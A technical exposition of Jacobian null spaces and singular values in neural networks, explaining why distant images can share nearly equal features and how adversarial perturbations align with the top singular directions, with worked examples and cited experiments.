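# Null Spaces of Jacobians: How Distant Inputs Can Have Nearly Equal Neural Network Features

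## Jacobians, singular values and the features of a network

Two images that look unrelated to a person can have nearly the same features in a neural network. Features are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from an image, and many methods treat images with close features as similar. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose in small steps until it looked like a photograph of a Scottish terrier. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, classified every image in the sequence, including the last, as a goose with very high confidence. They then added photographs of a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver, and could make almost any starting image resemble almost any other without reducing the network's confidence in the starting class.

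Two distant images can have nearly equal values for every feature, although this is harder to achieve than nearly equal confidence in one class, which is a single number. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) searched for such pairs in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*. The pairs seem to be rare among natural images, but a fairly simple search produces them.

When the network treats the terrier as a goose, it is not sensitive enough to the change in its input. The familiar adversarial example shows the opposite problem, in which a change too small for a person to notice produces a large change in the output, often a wrong label.

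To a first approximation, the network's Jacobian matrix accounts for both, and the rest of the argument depends on a few facts about it.

### From pixels to features

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

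In a classifier, "features" usually means the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer outputs. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix to produce one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into confidences that add up to one.

The part of a network that turns its n inputs into m features is a function f from n numbers to m numbers, called the feature map. When we study the logits instead, f includes the last layer and m is the number of classes. *Neural Expansion* (2026), a study of why networks classify new images correctly, works mostly with a small handwritten-digit network with layer sizes 784, 1,024, 512 and 10. For this network, n is 784, and m is 512 for the features and 10 for the logits. ResNet-50 has 150,528 inputs, 2,048 features and 1,000 logits.

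So m is usually smaller than n, though not at every depth. The digit network first widens its list from 784 to 1,024. In VGG16, an older image classifier, only the last of the six stages examined in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) has fewer outputs than the image has pixels. Networks narrow both because a classifier needs only enough numbers to tell its classes apart and because image networks contain layers that shrink the grid of pixels, for instance by keeping every second position. Smith and colleagues point out that all the earlier work in their area relied on such layers to perform well on images.

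### The Jacobian

Suppose the input changes slightly, from x to x + t, where t is a list of n small changes. The Jacobian J(x) gives the effect on the features. It is the m-by-n matrix that contains, as *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) puts it, "all possible scalar partial derivatives". The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes as input j changes and the other inputs stay put. Multiplying the matrix by the step adds up these effects:

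f(x + t) ≈ f(x) + J(x)t

This is the first-order approximation. For a smooth map, its error shrinks with the square of the length of t, so halving t cuts the error to about a quarter.

ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, but the linear approximation can be exact for them. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the Jacobian of such a network as a product of its weight matrices with a mask between consecutive matrices. The mask has a one for every unit whose input is positive at x and a zero for every other unit. As long as a step from x switches no unit on or off, the masks stay the same, the network is linear, and the approximation is exact. Once a unit switches, a different Jacobian applies. In both smooth and ReLU networks, the Jacobian J(x) depends on the input x.

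Some steps may have no first-order effect at all. The null space of J is the set of directions v with Jv = 0. The rank of J is the number of independent directions in which the features can move when t ranges over all possible steps. A basic result of linear algebra, the rank–nullity theorem, ties the two together:

rank of J + dimension of the null space of J = n

The features have only m coordinates, so the rank cannot exceed m, and the null space must have at least n − m dimensions. For the digit network that makes at least 272 dimensions for the features and at least 774 for the logits. For the features of ResNet-50 it makes at least 148,480. The bound depends only on the shape of the matrix. It holds at every input where the Jacobian exists, before training and after it, and no choice of weights can get around it. (If m is as large as n, the theorem guarantees nothing: there may be a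 null space or there may not.)

### Singular values

The null space sorts directions into those with no first-order effect and the rest. For most purposes that is too coarse, since a direction with a minute effect is in practice much like one with none. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, grades all the directions at once. It writes the Jacobian as

J = USVᵀ

The columns of V are n perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of inputs, each of length one. The columns of U are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of features. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A step of length one along vᵢ therefore moves the features by σᵢ along uᵢ. When m is smaller than n, there are only m singular values, and J maps the remaining n − m columns of V to zero. Those columns, together with any vᵢ whose singular value is zero, span the null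 space.

A small case can be done by hand. Take three inputs and two features, with the Jacobian

row 1: (1, 1, 0)
row 2: (0, 0, 2)

The first feature adds the first two inputs, and the second feature doubles the third. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives a 2-by-2 matrix with 2 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values are the square roots of the diagonal entries, √2 and 2. The singular value √2 goes with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, and 2 goes with (0, 0, 1). The direction perpendicular to both is (1, −1, 0)/√2. The matrix sends it to zero because raising the first input and lowering the second by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged. The rank, 2, and the dimension of the null space, 1, add up to 3, the number of inputs.

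The step (3, 1, 1) changes the features by (4, 2). So does the step (2, 2, 1), because the two steps differ by (1, −1, 0), which has no effect on the features. We therefore cannot tell from the features alone which of the two steps was taken.

The same bookkeeping works for any Jacobian. Split a step t into its components along the directions vᵢ, and call the size of each component aᵢ. Then the first-order change in the features has the squared length

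‖Jt‖² = σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + …

A step entirely in the first component moves the features as far as any step of its length can, while a step confined to directions with σᵢ = 0 does not move them.

The singular values describe how the features respond to small changes in an input, which is different from how the features of many images spread out in feature space. Chung and Kim (2026) compared the two in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, using 26 pretrained image networks and a task that requires matching pictures by which shape is where, without help from colour. Three standard measures of how evenly the features spread out had correlations of 0.02 to 0.11 with accuracy on the task. The effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of singular values that matter, had a correlation of 0.69. Some of this higher correlation may be due to architecture, since the three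 most accurate networks were also the only three with the ResNet-50 design. Still, well-spread features evidently don't guarantee any particular response to a change in the input.

### Opposite ends of one list

Suppose an attacker can change an image by a step of length at most r. To first order, the features then move by at most σ₁r, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and the attacker reaches this maximum with a step of length r along v₁.

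Common attacks do this without computing an SVD. They take steps along the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. By the chain rule, this gradient equals Jᵀg, where g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of f(x). In terms of the SVD of J, the gradient is a sum of the directions vᵢ, each with weight σᵢ(uᵢ·g). Directions in the null space get weight zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the null space. A direction with a large singular value gets a large weight unless g is small or nearly perpendicular to uᵢ.

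That last condition may not hold, because g depends on the loss and need not favour u₁, so how closely real attacks follow the top directions has to be measured. Roth and colleagues did this for a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. They computed full decompositions of the feature Jacobian and compared adversarial perturbations with each vᵢ. The perturbations aligned strongly with the first few directions and less with later ones. Singular vectors from a random network showed no such alignment. They also trained networks with a penalty on the largest singular value at each training image. These networks were as robust to attack as networks trained directly on adversarial examples, which is good evidence that attacks exploit the top directions rather than merely happening to align with them.

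*Neural Expansion* compares the loss gradient with ordinary differences between images. The gradient often had 80 to 95 percent of its projection within the top five singular directions, while the difference between two natural images typically had 20 to 40 percent. This explains why an adversarial change can be so much smaller than the difference between two photographs: most of it lies in the directions that change the features most. Still, 20 to 40 percent is a lot for five directions out of 784 or more, since a random direction would typically have less than a tenth of its length there. Ordinary image differences therefore do change the features, and the features of two unrelated photographs will not usually collide by chance.

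Features are insensitive to changes along input directions whose singular values are zero or small. In the goose experiment, only one confidence had to be preserved, so the relevant Jacobian has a single row, the gradient of that confidence. Every direction perpendicular to the gradient is in the null space, which has 150,527 dimensions for a photograph with 150,528 inputs. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise describe adversarial steps as running largely along the gradient and steps that preserve the confidence as perpendicular to it. With m features and n inputs, the Jacobian has m rows, and the null space has n − m dimensions if those rows are independent.

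Berardino and colleagues used a model's Jacobian to predict which small changes to an image people would notice most and least, and tested these predictions on people. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the directions vᵢ, and its eigenvalues are σᵢ². The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the change predicted to be most noticeable, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue gives the change predicted to be least noticeable.

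The contrast between the two ends applies to the Jacobian of the whole map from input to features, and does not carry over to each weight matrix inside a network. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that answer questions about images, using changes too small to see. As the attacks proceeded, the models' internal representations shifted towards the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices that came next. This is consistent with the contrast because they measured the whole internal representation, while the SVD of the Jacobian applies to the change in the input. A small input change can have a large effect by moving the content of an internal representation into directions that the next layer suppresses.

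The discussion so far covers one small step from one input. A step in the null space changes the Jacobian slightly, but if m is smaller than n, the new Jacobian also has a null space, so another step is possible. Smith and colleagues, who were studying whether networks preserve the distances between their inputs, explain that many such steps in a row can reach a distant input with almost the same features.

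## Directions in which a small step has almost no effect

Suppose a feature map f has n inputs and m features, with m less than n. By the rank–nullity theorem, at any input x where f has a Jacobian J, there are at least n − m perpendicular null directions, meaning directions v for which Jv = 0. A step of size t along any combination of them can change the features only through terms beyond first order.

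### At least n − m, and often more

At most m of the n input directions in the SVD have non-zero singular values, because the rank of the Jacobian can be lower than m. Smith and colleagues write that "only" m directions do and that the other n − m form a basis of the null space, a common wording that suggests exactly m singular values are non-zero.

Several ordinary parts of a network lower it. A ReLU feature that is off at x contributes a row of zeros to the Jacobian. If the outputs are softmax confidences, they always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero and the rank is at most m − 1. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, shifts a list of numbers to mean zero and rescales it to a fixed spread. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, a study of how to steer language models, note that its Jacobian sends two directions to zero: adding the same amount to every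 number, and stretching the list about its mean. Features that come straight out of such a layer therefore have a Jacobian of rank at most m − 2. (Implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the second direction nearly null instead of exactly null.)

Units in earlier layers also affect the rank, because the Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of matrices, and the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* that the masks between the weight matrices, which they call gates, can make the factors singular. If only 300 units of some layer are on at x, and no connection skips that layer, the rank is at most 300 however many features come later. *Neural Expansion* reports 512 non-zero singular values for the digit network, which has 512 features. That is the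 maximum, and the network can reach it only if all 512 feature units are on at x, or if the features are the values before the last ReLU.

The null space has at least n − m dimensions, since a rank below m only makes it larger. The table gives this minimum for four networks. The second is a Wide ResNet, a common classifier for CIFAR-10. The last is the image part of ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one feature space.

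| Network | Inputs n | Features m | Null directions, at least | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 784 | 512 | 272 | 35% |
| Wide ResNet | 3,072 | 640 | 2,432 | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 2,048 | 148,480 | 98.6% |
| ImageBind | 150,528 | 1,024 | 149,504 | 99.3% |

The share depends heavily on image resolution, because doubling a photograph's height and width multiplies n by four, while m usually stays the same.

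### The effect of a random direction

Null directions are so numerous in the larger networks that a random direction lies mostly among them. Let v be a direction of length one, with all directions equally likely, and let aᵢ be its component along vᵢ. The squares of the n components add up to one, and no component is special, so each square has an expected value of 1/n. Adding up the n − m directions that are certain to be null gives an expected squared share of (n − m)/n in the null space, or more if the rank is below m. The same substitution in the formula for ‖Jt‖² gives the expected squared effect on the features:

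expected ‖Jv‖² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²)/n

For ResNet-50, on average at least 98.6 percent of a random direction's squared length lies in the Jacobian's null space. The component outside the null space has at most 1.4 percent of the squared length, which corresponds to about 12 percent of the length. Random noise therefore does change the features, and a null step requires removing that component from the noise first.

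Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, computed ImageBind's full Jacobian at a photograph, a matrix with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, and found a few dominant singular values. They then moved the input short distances along the singular directions and measured how fast the features changed. The rates matched the singular values well, so the linear approximation was good over those distances.

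They also compared three kinds of direction. Along 10,000 random directions inside the null space, the features changed at consistently low rates. Along random directions not restricted to the null space, they changed much faster. The third kind came from a gradient procedure that searches for a small change that gives one image the features of another. Along these directions, the features changed about 100 times as fast as along the unrestricted random directions and about 10,000 times as fast as along the null directions. The null rates were not exactly zero, presumably because of curvature and rounding.

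The factor of 100 gives a rough bound on the singular values. No direction can have a first-order effect above σ₁, so σ₁² is at least 10,000 times the expected squared effect of a random direction. By the formula above, the sum of all the squared singular values is at most about 15 times σ₁², compared with 1,024 times σ₁² if all 1,024 singular values were equal.

### What remains after the first order

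A null step can still change the features, because the Jacobian changes along the way. Suppose the second derivatives of f have a bound β, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes the Jacobian by a matrix whose largest singular value is at most βd. At a fraction s of the way from x to x + t, the Jacobian differs from J(x) by at most βs‖t‖. The features there move at a rate that differs from J(x)t by at most βs‖t‖². Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives

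‖f(x + t) − f(x) − J(x)t‖ ≤ (β/2)‖t‖²

For a null step of length ε, the middle term on the left, J(x)t, disappears and the features move by at most βε²/2.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² shows that the bound can be exact. Its Jacobian at (1, 0) is (2, 0), so (0, 1) is a null direction. A step of length ε in that direction increases f by ε², from 1 to 1 + ε². Here β is 2, and the bound is also ε².

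Smith and colleagues give the error as "of order ‖t‖²", which leaves out β. For a real network β is hard to know and can be large, so the distance over which a null step has little effect has to be measured. An experiment in *Neural Expansion* started from 50 images of digits, followed 100 singular directions from each, and measured how far one could go before the angle between the true features and the linear prediction exceeded about 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.95). In the untrained network, the distance was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it was still about 0.4 along the directions with the largest singular values, but about 1.2 along those with the smallest.

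On that scale the two most distant inputs are 56 apart, so 1.2 is about 2 percent of the possible range. The criterion is also loose, because it allows the features to turn by 18 degrees, a considerable change when the linear prediction in a null direction is no change at all. Keeping the features nearly fixed requires shorter steps. In the same network, the predicted class changed much later, after an average distance of 11.5 along a singular direction.

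### Steps inside one linear piece

The error bound requires a smooth function. A ReLU network has kinks where its Jacobian jumps, so no finite β satisfies that requirement across them. Between kinks, the linear formula is exact, so a step in the Jacobian's null space that switches no unit on or off leaves every feature unchanged.

At the origin, the feature x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1) has Jacobian (1, 0). Raising x₂ has no effect until x₂ reaches 1, after which the feature rises at the same rate as x₂. In a larger network, crossing a boundary where a ReLU unit switches adds a term to the Jacobian. Along the step, this term is the product of two rates: how fast the step changes the unit's input, and how fast the features respond to the unit's output. Beyond the boundary, the features drift in proportion to the extra distance rather than its square. A step that crosses many boundaries adds many such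 terms, some of which may cancel.

Transformers contain softmax and other smooth operations, so a null step generally has some second-order effect. Salman and colleagues describe vision transformers as piecewise linear, but only approximately, because of softmax. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) treats a model's nonlinear factors as constants to obtain a "detached" Jacobian. This matrix reproduces the output at one input with a relative error of about one in a million, but it is very different a short distance away, so the result does not mean that language models have exactly linear pieces. The detached Jacobian's singular values fall off extremely fast, but they do not give the effect of a small step, because the ordinary Jacobian includes the derivatives of the factors that Golden held constant.

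### Zero and nearly zero

Many networks also have near-null directions, whose singular values are small but not zero. A step of length ε along vᵢ changes the features by at most

σᵢε + (β/2)ε²

If the singular value σᵢ is below βε/2, the first-order effect of a step of length ε in the corresponding direction is smaller than the allowance for curvature. For such a step, the direction is about as good as a null one. Halving ε halves this threshold, so which directions count as near-null depends on the step length.

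Because of rounding, a computed singular value that should be zero is usually a small positive number. Even finding the exact null space therefore requires a tolerance below which a singular value counts as zero. The tolerance is needed only for the m singular values, since rounding does not affect the n − m null directions that the shape of the matrix guarantees.

*Flat oceans* (2026), which studies how outputs respond to changes in the weights, counts a singular value as non-zero if it exceeds 10⁻⁹ times the largest one, and repeats the count with cut-offs of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². If the three counts agree, the spectrum has a clear gap and the rank is well defined. If they differ greatly, the singular values shrink gradually, and the rank partly depends on the choice of cut-off. If the rank is computed from the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which are the squared singular values, the 10⁻⁹ cut-off becomes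 10⁻¹⁸, a ratio too small for double-precision arithmetic to resolve reliably.

Wang and colleagues study how a small change in a language model's internal state affects its prediction of the next word, and show how a network can have many near-null directions without gaining exact ones. Each layer has as many outputs as inputs. If every layer's Jacobian is invertible, making the change at an earlier layer adds no exact null directions. Even the two directions that layer normalisation removes can survive, because a skip connection carries the original state around that step. But if a layer shrinks changes in every direction, more directions will have effects below any fixed threshold.

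Wang and colleagues measured the squared effects of different directions on the prediction of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with an internal state of 768 numbers. Within the first few hundred directions, the squared effects fell by a factor of more than a million, so the effects themselves fell by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Singular values of trained networks

Effective rank puts a number on how concentrated a spectrum is. Divide each squared singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ. The version of effective rank in the next study is

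exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models on 1,000 text samples. They multiplied the layers' Jacobians to get the effect of a change at the first layer on the last. The effective rank of the product was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, and 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B.

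Effective rank gives little weight to a long tail of small singular values, so Fernando and Guitchounts overstate their result when they conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from start to end. If a matrix has seven equal singular values, adding a thousand more, each one hundredth as large, raises its effective rank only from 7 to about 8. The typical ratio of largest to smallest singular value in a single layer of Llama was between about a hundred and a million. These ratios are finite, so the layers were invertible and the model had a great many weak directions but no exact null directions.

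Depth alone accounts for part of the concentration. Haas and colleagues studied products of L random matrices with gates between them. For large L, the i-th singular value is roughly exp(γᵢL), where the exponents γ₁, γ₂, … decrease, so the ratio between any two singular values grows exponentially with the number of layers. Their formula implies that neighbouring exponents near the top differ by about 1/(2n), where n is the number of open gates per layer. A wide network therefore needs many layers before neighbouring singular values near the top differ by a large factor. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements of OLMo 3 7B before training are consistent with this, although that model also has skip connections. The effective rank was about 4,006 for the last layer alone and about 326 for all the layers together.

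Training then concentrated OLMo's spectrum, reducing its figure from 326 to about 42. It had the opposite effect in the digit network of *Neural Expansion*, where the singular values fell off more slowly after training than before. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the same study found only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero and counted over 99.5 percent of the 3,072 directions as effectively null. The shape of the network alone can account for much of that percentage. The study's fully connected CIFAR-10 network has 1,024 features, so at least two thirds of its directions are null whatever its weights are.

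### Which directions training makes sensitive

A null space may contain realistic changes to an image or only meaningless noise. Its size does not tell us which, because the answer depends partly on how training shapes the Jacobian. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) gives a simple argument. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding multiples of δhᵀ, where h is the input to that layer and δ is an error signal. Each row of such an update is a multiple of h, so training does not change how the layer responds to a direction perpendicular to all its past inputs. The layer responds to that direction only through its random initial weights.

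Kang and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each hidden layer, they found the directions in which its activity varied most from image to image, then calculated how much of the Jacobian from that layer to the output lay along those directions. The Jacobian became aligned with them during training, and relatively few directions came to account for a large part of it. Describing the Jacobian still took substantially more directions than describing the activity, so the trained network also responded to directions in which its activity varied little. These Jacobians start from hidden layers, not from pixels, but the argument about weight updates applies equally to a first layer that takes pixels as input.

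Directions absent from the data are not necessarily null, because the random starting weights along them remain unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks them. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) makes the same point about the Jacobian of a piecewise linear classifier. A component perpendicular to a training input does not affect the output at that input, so training produces no gradient to remove it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) concludes that two language models can behave identically on the data and still have different Jacobians in directions that lead away from it. Good performance on a test set is therefore weak evidence about how a model responds to steps in those directions.

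A null direction can also be a realistic change to the image. Suppose that realistic images near x can vary in d independent directions. The Jacobian restricted to those directions still has rank at most m, so if d is greater than m, at least d − m independent combinations of realistic changes are null. For the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 30 directions of realistic variation, there are at least 20 such combinations. For the 640 features of the Wide ResNet, this argument guarantees null combinations only if realistic images near x vary in more than 640 independent directions.

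## From many small steps to a distant input

As a null step gets shorter, the bound βε²/2 on the change in the features shrinks faster than the step's length ε. Smith and colleagues therefore replace one long step with many short ones and recompute the null space before each.

Start at an input x₀, choose a direction in the null space of J(x₀), and move a distance ε to x₁. The null space of J(x₁) has usually turned a little, so choose a direction in the new one, move to x₂, and continue for N steps. The path has length C = Nε. Each step adds at most βε²/2 to the change in the features, so

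‖f(x_N) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ N · βε²/2 = βCε/2

If C stays fixed while ε shrinks, the number of steps grows as 1/ε and the bound on the change per step shrinks as ε², so the bound on the total change shrinks in proportion to ε. With C = 10 and β = 4, a single null step of length 10 could change the features by up to 200. A thousand steps of 0.01 change them by at most 0.2, and ten thousand steps of 0.001 by at most 0.02.

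Smith and colleagues wanted to show that a map from many inputs to fewer features must shrink some distances by more than any fixed factor. For a smooth map, one step is enough to show this, because the features move at most βε/2 times as far as the input does, and this ratio goes to zero with ε. Repeating the step makes it possible to reach an input far from the starting one.

However, the bound depends on the length of the path, and a path of length 10 can end where it began. Smith and colleagues rule this out by saying that we can "freely choose" the steps so that the inner product of any two is zero or positive. They conclude that, because these steps cannot cancel, the end point lies at a distance of order C from the start. We need to check whether the condition gives that distance and whether such steps always exist.

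### If no two steps oppose each other

The condition means that no two steps make an angle of more than 90 degrees. The squared distance from start to end is the sum of the inner products of all pairs of steps, including each step with itself. The N products of a step with itself contribute ε² each, and the others are at least zero. So the distance is at least ε√N, which equals √(Cε). This lower bound is weak because it goes to zero as ε does. For C = 10 and ε = 0.001, it is only 0.1.

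We can get a better bound because the inputs have only n dimensions, so more than n steps cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Let G be the N-by-N matrix of inner products between the steps after we scale each to length one. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and its rank is at most n. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace is N.

A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the entries of G add up to at least the sum of their squares. That sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of G. At most n eigenvalues differ from zero, and together they add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/n, the value when n of them are equal. The squared distance is ε² times the sum of the entries, which gives

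distance ≥ εN/√n = C/√n

This bound no longer depends on ε. A path that travels equally far along each of n perpendicular axes ends exactly this far from its start, so the bound cannot be improved in general. In the worst case, the path has to be √n times as long as the distance it covers, which is a factor of 28 for the digit network and about 388 for ResNet-50. A smaller ε can make up for the extra length. Smith and colleagues are right that, under their condition, the distance is of order C, with a constant that depends on n.

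Such steps are guaranteed to exist for the first n − m steps of the path. The null space has at least n − m dimensions, so when there are fewer than n − m earlier steps, some null direction is perpendicular to all of them. But N perpendicular steps of length ε cover a distance of only ε√N. For ResNet-50, 148,480 perpendicular steps of length 0.001 reach a distance of 0.39.

Beyond that point there may be no suitable choice left, and in some cases there cannot be one. For example, suppose every input with features close to those of x₀ lies within a distance D of x₀. Then C/√n cannot exceed D, so no path longer than D√n can satisfy the condition while its features stay that close.

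### Around a circle

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² shows the failure in two dimensions. At the starting point (1, 0), f is 1, and the inputs with the same value form a circle of radius 1. At any point except the origin, the null directions are the two directions tangent to the circle around the origin through that point. By Pythagoras' theorem, each null step of length ε raises f by exactly ε², the most that the bound allows, so the errors add without cancelling.

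After 314 steps of 0.01, always anticlockwise, the input is near (−1.015, 0.026), almost opposite the start, and f = 1.0314. The input is now about 2.0 from its starting point, while the feature has changed by 0.03.

This path breaks the condition on inner products. The first step points straight up. After about 158 steps, a quarter of the way round, the steps begin to point downwards, and their inner products with the first step become negative. Turning back would also break the condition, because a step back has a negative inner product with the step just taken. If the path had kept to the condition, it would have ended there, at a distance of 1.42.

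A path can therefore get further from its start than the condition allows, but only up to a limit. After a path of length C, the radius is √(1 + Cε), so the distance from the start is at most 1 + √(1 + Cε), which approaches 2 as ε shrinks. A path of length 100 goes around the circle about 16 times. If f is instead the sum of n squares, the null space at every point of the sphere has n − 1 dimensions, but every path still stays within about 2 of its start.

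Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, followed nearly the same path in a network with two inputs and one output, trained to approximate exp(x₁² + x₂² − 2), whose level sets are also circles. From (0.25, 0.25) they took 1.5 million steps of 0.000002, enough to go around the circle more than once. The output stayed at 0.154072, with errors below one in a million. With 150 steps of 0.05 instead, the path stayed on the circle for the first few steps and then left it.

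The calculation for an exact circle agrees with both results. The squared radius starts at 0.125 and grows by ε² per step. Over the short steps it grows by 0.000006, which raises the function by about 0.0000009. Over the long steps it would grow by 0.375, enough to double the radius.

Benfenati and Marta also ran into a practical form of the cancellation problem. The opposite of a null direction is also a null direction, and a numerical routine may return either, so a path can reverse and retrace itself. To prevent this, they flip any step whose inner product with the previous step is negative. Because this rule compares only neighbouring steps, it still lets the path go all the way round the circle. The rule helps much less in a null space with thousands of dimensions, where a path can turn by nearly 90 degrees at each step without breaking it and soon be heading back.

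### Random and persistent directions

For networks with many outputs, Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, pick a null direction at random at each step. They follow a single path because branching along every null direction from every point reached would produce too many points. For a ten-class digit classifier with 774 null dimensions, ten rounds of branching would produce at least 10²³⁰⁰ points. They estimate that the random path has about a 0.06 percent chance of returning to an image it has already visited.

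But a path can avoid old points without getting far from its start. Suppose that at each input a null direction and its opposite are equally likely. Then the next step is, on average, perpendicular to the displacement so far, so the expected squared distance from the start grows by exactly ε² per step. After N steps, the distance is typically about ε√N.

To reach a distance D, such a path needs about D²/ε² steps and so has length D²/ε. Putting this length into the error bound gives

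βCε/2 = βD²/2

The step length cancels, so the bound is the same as for one null step of length D, and smaller steps don't improve it.

The sum of n squares shows that this effect is real and not just the result of a loose bound. Every null step raises f by ε², so N steps raise it by Nε², which is also the expected squared distance. A random path to a distance of 0.5 therefore raises f by about 0.25, however short its steps are. In a network, some random steps may raise a feature and others lower it, so the drift can be far below the bound. The drift that remains for small ε depends on the average curvature of the features over the null directions, and reducing ε further does not remove it.

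Smith and colleagues give two search procedures, but both draw a new random direction at every step, so neither meets the condition in their argument. One projects the random direction onto the null space. The other, which they used in their experiments, makes a projection that has a similar aim but takes less computation. Their results on CIFAR-10 look like those of a random path. In seven versions of the network, trained with different degrees of regularisation, the search ended at a distance of between 4.45 and 4.48 from the original image. One would expect such similar distances if they depended only on the length and number of the steps. The feature distances, which do depend on the network, ranged from 0.45 to 0.92.

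A path that keeps heading the same way does much better. Fix a target direction v of length one. At each input, let P be the projection onto the null space there, so that Pv is the part of v that lies in the null space, and take the step εPv. Since Pv is perpendicular to the rest of v, the step makes progress along v of

ε⟨Pv, v⟩ = ε‖Pv‖²

The step has length ε‖Pv‖, so it changes the features by at most βε²‖Pv‖²/2. The change per unit of progress along v is therefore at most βε/2, whatever the size of Pv. Once the path has advanced by D in the direction v, its end point is at least D from the start, and the features have changed by at most βDε/2.

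With this repair, the distance no longer depends on every pair of steps having a non-negative inner product. The path only has to keep making progress along v, and the error still vanishes with ε. For ResNet-50 and a random v, the expected value of ‖Pv‖² at the start is at least 0.986, so the projection typically removes very little of v in the first steps. But P changes along the path, and Pv can shrink even if the null space stays large.

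The path stalls where Pv is zero, which means every null direction is perpendicular to v. On the circle, a path from (1, 0) with v = (0, 1) climbs, slows and stops near the top, about 1.41 from its starting point. With v = (−1, 0), which points straight at the furthest point of the circle, the path never starts, because the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical. A tiny push up or down sets it moving, and it continues almost to (−1, 0). A path can therefore stall even when it could move further with almost no change in the features.

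The goose-to-terrier path of Balasubramanian and colleagues works in much the same way, except that v is the difference between the target image and the current one, recomputed at each step. They ran the method from about 1,000 photographs towards five targets each. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the typical difference between the end point and the target was 0.008 per pixel value, or about two of 255 brightness levels. This was easier than keeping all the features fixed, partly because the method also nudges the confidence back up after each step. It also has only the confidence to preserve, so it stalls only where the remaining difference is parallel to a single gradient. A path that preserves 2,048 features stalls wherever the remaining difference is any linear combination of their gradients.

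### Counting crossings in a ReLU network

The bound βCε/2 does not apply to ReLU networks, which have no finite β. For these networks, we can instead count the boundaries that the path crosses, where a unit switches on or off.

The features drift only once a null step has crossed a boundary. The Jacobian then jumps by the matrix awᵀ, where w is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to the network's input, and a is the rate at which the features respond to the unit's output. (In one direction of crossing the jump has a minus sign.) The largest singular value of this matrix is ‖a‖‖w‖. Let κ be the largest such value over all crossings on the path. Each crossing then adds at most κ to the rate at which the features drift, and the drift lasts at most until the end of the step, when the null space is computed afresh. For a path with K crossings in all,

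‖f(x_N) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ κKε

If the path meets ρ boundaries per unit of length, then K = ρC and the bound becomes κρCε. This has the same form as the bound for smooth functions, with κρ in place of β/2.

In principle K can be enormous. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) recalls a construction in which 3k + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth. Adding a little noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth, and ordinary networks have far fewer linear pieces. For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected number of pieces along a fixed curve grows only in proportion to the number of units. They also trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it throughout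 training. Their theorem does not strictly cover a null-space path, because the path depends on the weights and so is not a fixed curve. Still, a count of the same order as the number of units seems a reasonable guess for a path of similar extent that does not double back.

They also measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. The average was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n for a network with n units, or 0.0004 to 0.0015 for 1,000 units. A null step shorter than the distance from its starting input to the nearest boundary leaves the features exactly unchanged.

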